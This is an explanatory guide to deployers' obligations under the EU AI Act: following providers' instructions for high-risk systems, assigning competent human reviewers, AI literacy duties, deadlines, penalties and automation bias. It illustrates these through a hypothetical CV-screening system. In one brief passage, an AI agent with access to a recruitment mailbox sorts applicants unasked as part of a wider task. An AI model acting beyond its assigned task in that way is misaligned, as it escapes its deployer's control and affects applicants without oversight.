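# Following AI providers' instructions and training staff to review AI outputs critically: what deployers must do and what works

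## Who the duties bind, what they are and when they apply

An organisation that uses an AI system built by someone else can guard against the system's mistakes in two main ways. It can follow the builder's instructions on what the system is for and where it tends to fail, and it can have its own staff check the outputs before anyone acts on them. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and will make both of these legal duties for certain uses. A third duty, to help staff understand the AI they work with, already applies. How many errors staff catch is an empirical question, which psychologists were studying in aircraft cockpits decades before the AI Act.

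### The parties and the terms

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a CV-screening system from a software company. The system recommends inviting or rejecting each candidate. Eight recruiters review the recommendations and can overrule any of them. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful recruiter with the whole file would decide otherwise, there are 1,000 wrong recommendations a year. That is 125 for each recruiter, or slightly more than one every two working days.

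The software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The recruiters work under the employer's authority and are not deployers themselves, so the duties fall on the employer. Article 2 of the Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. For example, a New York firm that uses the system to screen applicants for its Dublin office would be covered.

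The instructions for use are the information a provider gives the deployer about a system's intended purpose and proper use. The intended purpose is the use the provider means the system for, including its context and conditions. Providers define it in sales material and technical documentation as well as in the instructions, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A deployer that wants to know what its system is for should therefore keep the sales material too.

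The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, credit and employment. The invented system is high-risk under Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as one of its examples.

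Human oversight here means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and can override or stop it. The eight recruiters are the reviewers the employer assigns to that job.

An employer's system does not escape the high-risk class just because a recruiter makes every final decision. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists human involvement among the criteria the Commission's draft addresses, but the Act's own text settles the question. Annex III covers systems meant to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates, whoever takes the decision afterwards. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal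 characteristics is profiling. The Act also requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so the requirement would make no sense if oversight took the system out of that class.

A deployer can also become a provider, often without noticing. Under Article 25(1), this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the invented employer had ranked CVs with a general-purpose chatbot instead of the specialist product, although the chatbot's provider clearly ruled out recruitment. The employer would probably then have a provider's obligations, which are much heavier than a deployer's, and might have to meet them without the original provider's help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, obliges an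 original provider to give a new one documentation and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, a chatbot marketed as fit for everything is high-risk from the outset unless the provider's materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote them. It therefore makes sense for a deployer to read both the terms and the sales material before using a general tool for a purpose listed in Annex III.

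### What can go wrong in review

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Article 14 of the AI Act uses the term and requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, particularly where the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

It leads to what human-factors researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, the invented system misreads a nurse's registration and recommends rejection, and the recruiter rejects the application even though the valid registration number is on the first page. An omission error is missing something because the system failed to flag it. The system might pass an application without warning that its employment dates cannot all be true, and the recruiter does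 not check them, but would have spotted the clash when reading the CV unaided.

An employer checking its recruiters' reviews afterwards can find commission errors by re-examining the recommendations they accepted. Omission errors are harder to count because there is no alert to trace, so someone has to go back to the original applications to find them.

Reviewers can fail by accepting AI outputs that are wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting outputs that are right (under-reliance). The AI in the invented example makes 9,000 correct recommendations a year, so a recruiting team that became suspicious of every output could also do a lot of damage.

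### The three duties

Two of the duties come from Article 26, the Act's main provision on deployers, and the third from Article 4:

- Under Article 26(1), deployers of high-risk systems must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use those systems in accordance with the instructions for use.
- Under Article 26(2), they must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".
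- Under Article 4, providers and deployers of AI systems must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, and of others who operate or use the systems on their behalf.

AI literacy here means the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. Article 4 covers AI systems of every risk class, so it applies to the hypothetical employer's recruiters, agency recruiters working on the employer's behalf, and a marketing assistant who drafts copy with a chatbot. The two Article 26 duties apply only to high-risk systems.

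Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not require a set number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. An employer with 10,000 applications decides for itself whether eight recruiters are enough to review them, though an authority might later dispute that decision.

The same article also sets duties on input data, monitoring, logs and incident reporting, as well as two duties to tell people about the system. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer whose Annex III system helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. In the invented example, the deployer owes this second duty to the job applicants.

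### When each duty applies

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, although legislators softened its wording in 2026. Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which had made compliance costlier than expected.

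This amendment is dated 8 July 2026. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, gives the same date for its signature and 24 July for its publication in the Official Journal. It entered into force on the third day after publication, 27 July, six days before the original deadline that it postponed. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also gives 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, wrongly has the Parliament and the Council adopting the regulation on 29 May 2026. A footnote in the act records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

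The rules for regulated products depend on more than the date of 2 August 2028, because Annex I has two parts. Section A includes medical devices, and a hospital using a high-risk diagnostic system in that section will have to comply with Article 26 from that date. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where equivalent product rules can limit certain AI Act obligations for Section A products. These limits may affect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to follow the instructions even where a medical-device law governs part of their content instead of the AI Act.

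Only a handful of the AI Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and Article 26 is not one of them. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the separate machinery regulation, but the provisions it must carry over are requirements for systems and their makers, and they don't include Article 26. So a factory whose only high-risk AI is a safety component in a machine seems to have no Article 26 duties, though Article 26 would still apply if the factory also used AI to screen CVs.

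### Systems already on the market

Many deployers will have used their systems for years by December 2027, and Article 111(2) contains a transitional rule for them. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only once its design changes significantly on or after that date.

The exemption depends on when the first unit of the model reached the EU market, not on when a particular customer bought it. The European Parliament and Council state in recital 39 that if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy a CV-screening system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the provider first sold that model in 2026 and has not changed its design since.

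| Annex III system | Deployer's position under Article 26 |
|---|---|
| First unit on the market before 2 December 2027, design unchanged | No duties until a significant design change |
| Same, but the system is intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| First unit on the market on or after 2 December 2027 | Duties from the first day of use |

The natural reading is that the same scheme runs from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amended rule leaves some doubt because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" as if there were only one, but Article 113 now gives different dates for the two groups of system.

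How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider had not planned for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That test is hard to apply to an old system, which never had such an assessment. Screening software also rarely stays unchanged. Correcting a typo on a results page will not count, but replacing the model that scores candidates might well, and the provider decides whether to replace it, possibly without asking its customers. An employer relying on the exemption would want its provider to confirm when the model first went on sale and to give notice of design changes before they take effect.

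The exemption has a drawback for the deployer too. Until the design changes, the provider of an old system is also exempt from the high-risk rules, including those on what the instructions must contain and on building the system so that people can oversee it. The employer in the example may therefore have no duty to follow the instructions, but the instructions it has may be poor.

Article 111(2) exempts operators of old systems from "this Regulation", except for the prohibited practices in Article 5. Read literally, this could also remove the AI literacy duty in Article 4 for those systems. Recital 39 supports the opposite reading, because it describes the grace period in terms of the provisions on high-risk systems. A deployer would be unwise to rely on the literal reading and stop training its staff, especially as Article 4 will usually cover other AI tools in the same office. Data-protection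 and discrimination law apply to the old system in any case.

### Penalties

Under Article 99(4) of the AI Act, a deployer that breaches its obligations under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extends that relief to small mid-caps, the EU's class of companies just above the SME limits. If the invented employer has an annual turnover of €100 million, its ceiling is €3 million as a small mid-cap and €15 million as a larger company.

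These are maximum fines, and national authorities set the actual amount based on factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the deployer was negligent. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. No one can be fined under Article 26 before it applies, so the earliest case against an employer would concern conduct in December 2027.

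Article 4 is not on the list, and the Omnibus did not add it, so there is ordinarily no EU-wide fine for a deployer that neglects AI literacy. But under the amended Article 99(1), member states must lay down penalties or other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act by operators, and these may include warnings and non-monetary measures. The legal consequences of neglecting Article 4 therefore depend on national law and may differ between countries. The legislators seem to have had little desire to punish such neglect, as they call AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions" in recital 8.

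Deployers can face a greater risk of fines if they belong to a corporate group that develops both the AI system they use and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, supervises many such systems, and its powers extend to deployers within the group. For these deployers, the Omnibus extends the Article 99(4) fines to breaches of any applicable provision, expressly including those that Article 99(4) does not list. A subsidiary that uses its parent's AI system could therefore face a large fine for ignoring Article 4, while an outside customer using the same system would answer to a national authority. The invented employer is in the same position as the outside customer because it bought its software from an unrelated company.

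### Guidance and standards

There is little official guidance on Article 26 so far. The AI Act called for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published a draft in May and consulted on it until 23 June. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), the draft's 167 pages cover only whether a system is high-risk, not what its deployer must then do. The Commission promised separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, and others on how responsibility shifts between companies under Article 25.

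The guidelines on deployers' obligations had apparently not been published by early December 2026. The classification guidelines may not be final either. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as a draft after the Omnibus passed, alongside draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. It set no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines, but it set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law. A recital states only that supporting measures should be ready "in due time".

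Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still have some influence on enforcers, because Article 99(1) requires member states to take them into account in their penalty regimes. A deployer that writes its review procedure in 2026 has only the text of the Act to work from and may have to revise the procedure when the Commission publishes its guidelines.

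Technical standards are late as well. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament timeline, they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, including those on human oversight and on the information that must accompany a system. An employer choosing CV-screening software today cannot ask the seller to show conformity with either of these, so it has to read the instructions and test the override function itself.

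## Turning the provider's instructions into working rules

Article 13 of the AI Act lists what a provider must put in the instructions for a high-risk system. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the information to be concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. Recital 72 adds that the instructions should be in a language deployers can easily read. But even good instructions are written for a company as a whole. A recruiter with 20 applications to review in a morning needs to know which ones to read in full and what to do when a recommendation looks wrong, so the employer has to turn the provider's instructions into rules for particular people.

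### What the instructions must contain

The intended purpose determines which vacancies the employer may use the system for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer with a screening system that ranks candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The system's conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, covered that use. The retailer would want a list of the job titles that count as entry-level, so that a recruiter filling a shift supervisor vacancy does not have to decide alone whether the job qualifies.

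The provider must also state the level of accuracy to expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A single percentage is not much use because it doesn't show which kind of error the system makes. Suppose the invented system recommends inviting 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants and rejecting 8,000, and its provider reports 90% accuracy. If all 1,000 wrong recommendations are invitations, half of the invited candidates should not be on the list, and interviewers will soon notice. If they are all rejections, one rejected applicant in eight deserved an interview, but interviewers won't notice because they never meet these applicants. The employer should ask for the two error rates separately and have recruiters spend most of their review time on the type of recommendation that contains the errors. If the provider warns that accuracy drops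 on scanned documents, the employer can set its application form to refuse image files, or tell recruiters to judge scans without the recommendation.

The instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Similar qualifiers apply to input-data specifications and to information that helps deployers interpret outputs, so a provider could leave all of these out and argue that its instructions were complete. That argument would be weak for a system that sorts job applicants. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, and the provider discloses that 30% of recommendations about such applicants are wrong. Recruiters who read those 500 files in full could find up to 150 of the 1,000 errors, compared with about 50 if they read 500 files picked at random.

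The instructions must describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A deployer can prohibit each listed misuse and, where the software allows, block it technically. The Act does not require deployers to anticipate every other abuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26(1) as the deployer's primary duty relating to misuse, and finds no duty on deployers to anticipate new malicious uses of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

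Where applicable, the provider must explain how to interpret the output. Recruiters need that explanation on the screen where they assess candidates. If a score of 70 means a candidate outranks 70% of earlier applicants, a recruiter who reads it as a 70% chance that the candidate will do the job well will misinterpret every score. The provider must also describe the human oversight measures, such as an override button or a second person's confirmation, and the employer must assign them to people competent to carry them out.

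The IT department handles maintenance. The instructions cover the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, its updates, and any changes the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment. An IT manager can compare each release note with the list of planned changes and query anything that is not on it. Even a planned update can cause problems in connected systems. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's ward monitor uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. A routine recalibration makes the risk scores more accurate but can push the unchanged ward monitor outside the range its maker validated. A hospital that connects systems in this way has to check both sets of instructions whenever either system is updated.

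Where relevant, the provider also explains how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control, unless other law provides otherwise. If the logs are stored on the vendor's servers, the contract should specify who keeps them and how the employer gets access. The written procedure should also include the provider's contact details, since a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

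Some deployers need the same information for formal assessments. Under Article 26(9), they must use it, where applicable, in their data protection impact assessment. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system; Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article in its current form. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council that bought the CV-screening system would have to describe how it carries out human oversight "according to the instructions for use", but the private employer in the invented example would not.

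### What Article 26(1) requires

Article 26(1) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures". Technical measures include access rights, locked settings and a form that rejects unreadable files. Organisational measures include written rules, training and a named person who keeps the rules up to date. The same phrase appears in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to weigh cost, the state of the art and the risk to people when they choose security measures. Article 26 doesn't list any factors, so an employer would probably have to justify its measures by the seriousness of the decision and how easily staff could depart from a given instruction.

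The Act's wording suggests that an employer with sensible measures does not breach it every time a recruiter ignores them. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that users of high-risk systems "shall use such systems in accordance with the instructions", but the final text requires them to take measures to that end. The Court of Justice read similar words in the GDPR this way in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about hackers who stole data from the Bulgarian tax agency. It held that the theft did not in itself prove that the agency's security measures were inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove they were appropriate. Whether the Court would apply the same reasoning to Article 26 is unknown. An employer hoping to rely on it would need records of its measures that date from before the recruiter's lapse.

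VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from a German engineering association, summarises the duty as using the system "exclusively" in accordance with the instructions, but Article 26(1) does not include that word. A deployer that adds its own precautions, such as reading every rejected application when the provider recommends reading a sample, still acts in accordance with the instructions. VDE's stricter reading is more accurate for uses the provider never mentioned, because the instructions define the purpose and conditions of use.

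Deployers must take their measures "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". This reference is puzzling because neither paragraph explains how to follow instructions. Paragraph 3 preserves other legal duties and the deployer's freedom to organise its work, and paragraph 6 is about keeping logs. Paragraph 4 on input data or paragraph 5 on monitoring would have been a more natural choice. The reference is apparently not a numbering slip, since the 2021 proposal referred to paragraphs 2 and 5, which contained earlier versions of the same two provisions. The numbers moved up by one when the legislators inserted a paragraph on oversight staff. The most workable reading is that paragraph 3 qualifies the duty and the logs kept under paragraph 6 provide evidence of how the deployer carried it out. If the reference confined the duty to keeping logs, paragraph 1 would add nothing to paragraph 6.

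The freedom in paragraph 3 covers only how a deployer organises its "own resources and activities" to implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. If the provider requires a second person to confirm each rejection, the employer can choose who that is and when they do it, but can't drop the second person to save money.

Paragraph 3 also leaves all other legal duties in place. An employer that follows the instructions exactly can still break discrimination law if the system disadvantages older applicants.

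### Input data

Article 26(4) separately requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that they control those data. Input data are the data the system uses to produce an output, so the duty does not cover the data the provider used to train it.

The hypothetical employer controls the application form, the job requirements it enters and the conversion of files before the system reads them, but not what candidates write about themselves. If its form has room for only the last three jobs, a nurse with 25 years of experience might have to leave out the most relevant one, and the system would score an incomplete career. The employer could comply by letting applicants attach a full CV and by checking a few converted files against the originals each month. If the vendor runs the application portal, the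 employer controls less, so its duty is smaller.

"Sufficiently representative" is harder to apply because the phrase suits a dataset, and a single CV can't be representative. It makes more sense where a deployer supplies a body of data, such as when an employer uploads the files of 50 successful employees as a benchmark for scoring applicants. If 45 of those employees are men from the same two universities, the employer has created a representativeness problem.

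This duty worries some businesses. In interviews for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an AI provider reported that customers had become less willing to buy because Article 26 makes them responsible for the suitability of their data and for following instructions. A large industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications feared enormous administrative work. These are impressions from interested parties, and the provider was relaying its customers' fears. The company also assumed that almost all of its applications would eventually count as AI systems, but Article 26(4) covers only high-risk ones.

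### When the instructions are vague, incomplete or unworkable

The provider must write clear and complete instructions, but Article 26 does not tell a deployer what to do if they are poor. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. However, a complaint takes time, and the employer still has to fill its vacancies in the meantime.

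The easiest step is to ask the provider in writing. The Act defines instructions for use broadly enough that a written reply probably becomes part of them. If the employer asks whether the system can handle part-time careers and the provider replies that it never tested the system on them, the employer can base a rule on that reply.

An employer can also test the system on its own applications. Suppose the provider reports that 10% of recommendations are wrong but doesn't say what kinds of vacancy it tested. The employer takes 300 past applications, has recruiters judge each one from the whole file without seeing the recommendation, and compares the results. If the provider's figure holds, about 30 recommendations should be wrong, and allowing for chance, the number would usually fall between 20 and 40. If the employer finds 60, the figure doesn't hold for its applications. The test relies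 on the recruiters' judgements being sound, and the employer needs a lawful basis under data protection law for reusing old applications. The Act does not expressly require deployers to run this test, but an authority might be reluctant to accept an employer's measures as appropriate if the employer had ignored an obvious gap.

The simplest answer is often to narrow the use. If the instructions don't mention apprenticeships, the employer can choose not to use the system for them. This fits the text well, because the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so a deployer that stays well inside those limits is following the instructions.

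Instructions can also be clear but take too long to follow. Suppose the provider requires a recruiter to spend 15 minutes on each application before seeing the system's recommendation. For 10,000 applications a year, that comes to 2,500 hours, or nearly eight working weeks for each of the eight recruiters. Letting recruiters skip the 15 minutes would breach Article 26(1), but the employer could ask the provider to approve a different procedure, use the system for fewer vacancies, or stop using it.

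The Act rules out deployment in only a few situations. Under Article 26(8), for example, a public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is not in the EU database. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*, which has no official standing, goes further. It advises deployers not to put a system into service if the provider refuses to supply the instructions, the CE marking or the declaration of conformity. For other missing documents, it recommends recording the gap, assessing the risk and compensating for it. Most of this is sensible practice, but the advice on missing instructions follows from the law, since deployers can't comply with a duty to follow instructions they don't have.

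*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) draws on risk management theory to reach a similar view, that a deployer can reasonably manage the risks of its own context only if the provider has given it adequate information and the system is open enough to adapt. An employer has the most leverage over both before it signs the contract, when it can require the provider to supply the information listed in Article 13(3) and to send updated instructions.

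### When a departure makes the deployer a provider

Most departures from the instructions are breaches of Article 26(1). An employer that postpones updates for a year or switches off a required confirmation step is non-compliant but remains a deployer. If it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, it becomes a provider under Article 25(1).

Rebranding means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that buys a system and sells it to clients as its own product is clearly rebranding it. An employer whose logo appears at the top of the applicants' page is a less obvious case, because the logo may identify only the employer, not the maker of the software. The Act lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract, so it is worth agreeing on this before adding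 the logo.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment. In Schnurr's example, the retailer's HR department starts using its screening system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

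Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- HR retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

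Adjusting the weights on the settings page is probably the safest of these changes for the retailer, because a vendor that offers this setting presumably planned for customers to use it. The instructions should state the permitted range. Retraining is riskier, since it may change accuracy for some groups of applicants in ways nobody has assessed. If the vendor replaces the model, the retailer does not become a provider, because the vendor made the change, but the retailer will need new instructions and a new local test.

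The Act does not make clear whether using the system for all vacancies would make the retailer a provider. Article 25(1)(c), on changed purposes, covers only systems "not... classified as high-risk", and the retailer's system already is. A substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has not changed the software. Schnurr thinks that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but that it is unclear whether expanding the purpose within a single listed use is too. Either way, the retailer would breach Article 26(1) by using the system outside its instructions.

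Schnurr recommends generally excluding routine changes from the definition, and suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and technology companies have an interest in a high threshold for what counts as substantial. The paper's description of the open questions is sound regardless of who supported it.

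Under Article 16, an employer that became a provider would need a quality management system and would have to keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking and register the system, even though it did not write the software. If the original provider has to help, its duty expressly includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, but it can still protect its trade secrets.

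### A recruiter who ranks CVs with a chatbot

Suppose one of the eight recruiters pastes 40 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank the best ten. The employer's legal position depends partly on what the provider has published about permitted uses.

If the provider forbids recruitment uses in all its materials, the recruiter has changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer may therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, with no right to the original provider's help. It has probably also broken the chatbot's terms of service.

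If the usage policy doesn't mention hiring, the other materials matter more. If they make the chatbot high-risk from the outset under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the employer would be a deployer under Article 26. However, a company that never regarded its chatbot as high-risk is unlikely to have written the instructions that Article 13 requires, so the employer could be required to follow instructions that don't exist. One could also argue that the chatbot "has not been classified as high-risk", because its provider never classified it that way. On that reading, Article 25(1)(c) would still apply and the employer would become the provider. The draft doesn't settle which reading is correct.

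A usage policy might also allow hiring uses provided a person checks the results. Even with that check, the chatbot would still be classed as high-risk, just as specialist screening software would. The draft guidelines confirm this, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

Commentators disagree about which uses of a general-purpose AI tool make an employer a provider. Data Protection Report treats using one for a high-risk purpose as enough, and gives creating a CV-sifting agent as another example. Schnurr agrees that a company becomes a provider if it builds a recruiting tool on top of a chatbot, with a fixed prompt that returns a ranked shortlist. He finds it less clear when HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates by hand, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. The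 invented recruiter falls between these cases because they built no tool but asked the chatbot to rank the candidates. Since Annex III lists evaluating candidates, an employer would be wise to assume that the recruiter's request is enough to make it a provider.

An AI agent with access to a recruitment mailbox might sort applicants as part of a wider task without being asked. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour.

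Data Protection Report advises deployers to adopt a policy and, ideally, technical controls to avoid becoming a provider by accident. In the draft guidelines' examples, as the blog reports them, a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already listed may qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but one that works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job does not. The employer could therefore let recruiters use an approved chatbot to word an advertisement from their own list, forbid them to use it to choose the requirements, and block the uploading of CVs. A ban on uploads may be stricter than the law requires, but recruiters will find it easier to follow than a rule that depends on the difference between summarising and ranking.

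### How hospitals handle the same duty

Hospitals had similar duties long before the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, mainly binds manufacturers and sellers. Manufacturers must supply instructions that mention any special training users need. The regulation leaves most rules on operating devices in hospitals to the member states.

Germany has such rules in its regulation for operators of medical devices, the Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung, which it reissued in 2025. Hospitals may operate devices only for their intended purpose, and only people with the necessary training or knowledge and experience may use them. Users must follow the instructions and make sure before each use that the device is working properly. They also need an introduction to the device unless it is self-explanatory or they have already had one on an identical model. For certain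 higher-risk devices, including ventilators and defibrillators, the manufacturer or someone acting with its agreement must first test the device on site and instruct someone the hospital has appointed.

These rules are more specific than Article 26 in ways an employer could copy. The German regulation binds the individual nurse or doctor as well as the hospital, and it requires the introduction to cover the particular device. Article 26 binds only the deployer and does not mention product-specific instruction. The invented employer could ask its vendor to introduce each recruiter to the system before their first live case, and keep a dated record. A German hospital with an AI diagnostic device will have to comply with both sets of rules once Article 26 applies to such products in August 2028.

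### Whether people read instructions

A duty to follow instructions does not ensure that staff read them. For *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (2016), Blackler and colleagues gave questionnaires on domestic and personal products to 170 people over seven years and followed 15 others through diaries and interviews. Most people did not read the manuals, and more educated people were less likely to do so. This finding may not apply to staff whose employer requires them to read something. Still, it gives employers little reason to expect that graduates in an HR department will study a long PDF unprompted.

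The evidence is better on whether professionals stay within a product's approved uses. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the use of common drugs by American office-based doctors in 2001 was for purposes the regulator had not approved, and that about 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. Off-label prescribing is legal in the United States and can be good medicine, so the 21% is not a rate of misconduct. But the findings show that highly trained people often go beyond a product's stated purpose, frequently without good evidence.

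Neither study involved AI, and providers do not yet have to supply the instructions that Article 13 describes, so there is little to measure so far. In the meantime, an employer can measure its own compliance. For example, if recruiters must open the full application before confirming a rejection, the system's log may show how often they did. Where possible, it makes sense to build a rule into the software so that staff do not have to remember it.

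### Four instructions turned into rules

The instructions below and the system they belong to are invented. Each rule has one owner, so that someone notices when it stops working.

| Provider's instruction | Employer's rule | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for office and nursing vacancies | Recruiters use the system only for job titles on the approved list and handle all others by hand | Head of recruitment | Dated list of approved job titles |
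| Accuracy falls on scanned documents | The application form refuses image files; recruiters judge any remaining scans without the recommendation | HR systems manager | Monthly count of scans and a check of ten converted files |
| A person must read the full application before confirming a rejection | The system accepts a rejection only after the recruiter has opened the file and entered a reason | Recruitment team leader | System log, which the employer keeps for at least six months |
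| Install updates within 30 days | The IT manager compares the release note with the provider's planned changes and repeats the 300-application test if accuracy may have changed | IT manager | Version number, installation date and test result |

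## Appointing reviewers whose judgement counts

Recruiters who are required to open the full application before confirming a rejection may still confirm it without assessing the application. Whether they assess it properly depends heavily on what they know about the system, how long they have for each case and what happens to them when they disagree with its output. The AI Act divides responsibility for these conditions between the provider and the deployer.

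### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, either by building oversight measures into the system or by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text on Eduverse shows that the 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 26(2).

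The provider has failed if the hypothetical screening system has no way to reverse a recommendation. If the system has an override button, an employer that requires recruiters to get a manager's signature before pressing it is responsible for that problem.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The employer also has to supply something for each.

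| Ability in Article 14(4) | Example for a recruiter | What the employer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notices that every nurse from one agency gets a low score | A short summary of known weaknesses and someone to report patterns to |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Looks for evidence against a recommendation before accepting it | Training and enough time to look |
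| Interpret the output correctly | Reads a score of 70 as a rank, not as a probability | An explanation on the assessment screen |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invites a candidate the system would reject | Written authority to do so without a second signature |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Gets screening halted when a faulty update rejects everyone | A named person who can halt it and a manual procedure to fall back on |

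The item on automation bias offers limited protection, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. It is also hard to prove that the bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, concludes that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove this for now. An authority investigating an employer will probably find it easier to examine working conditions, such as how many cases a reviewer handles per hour.

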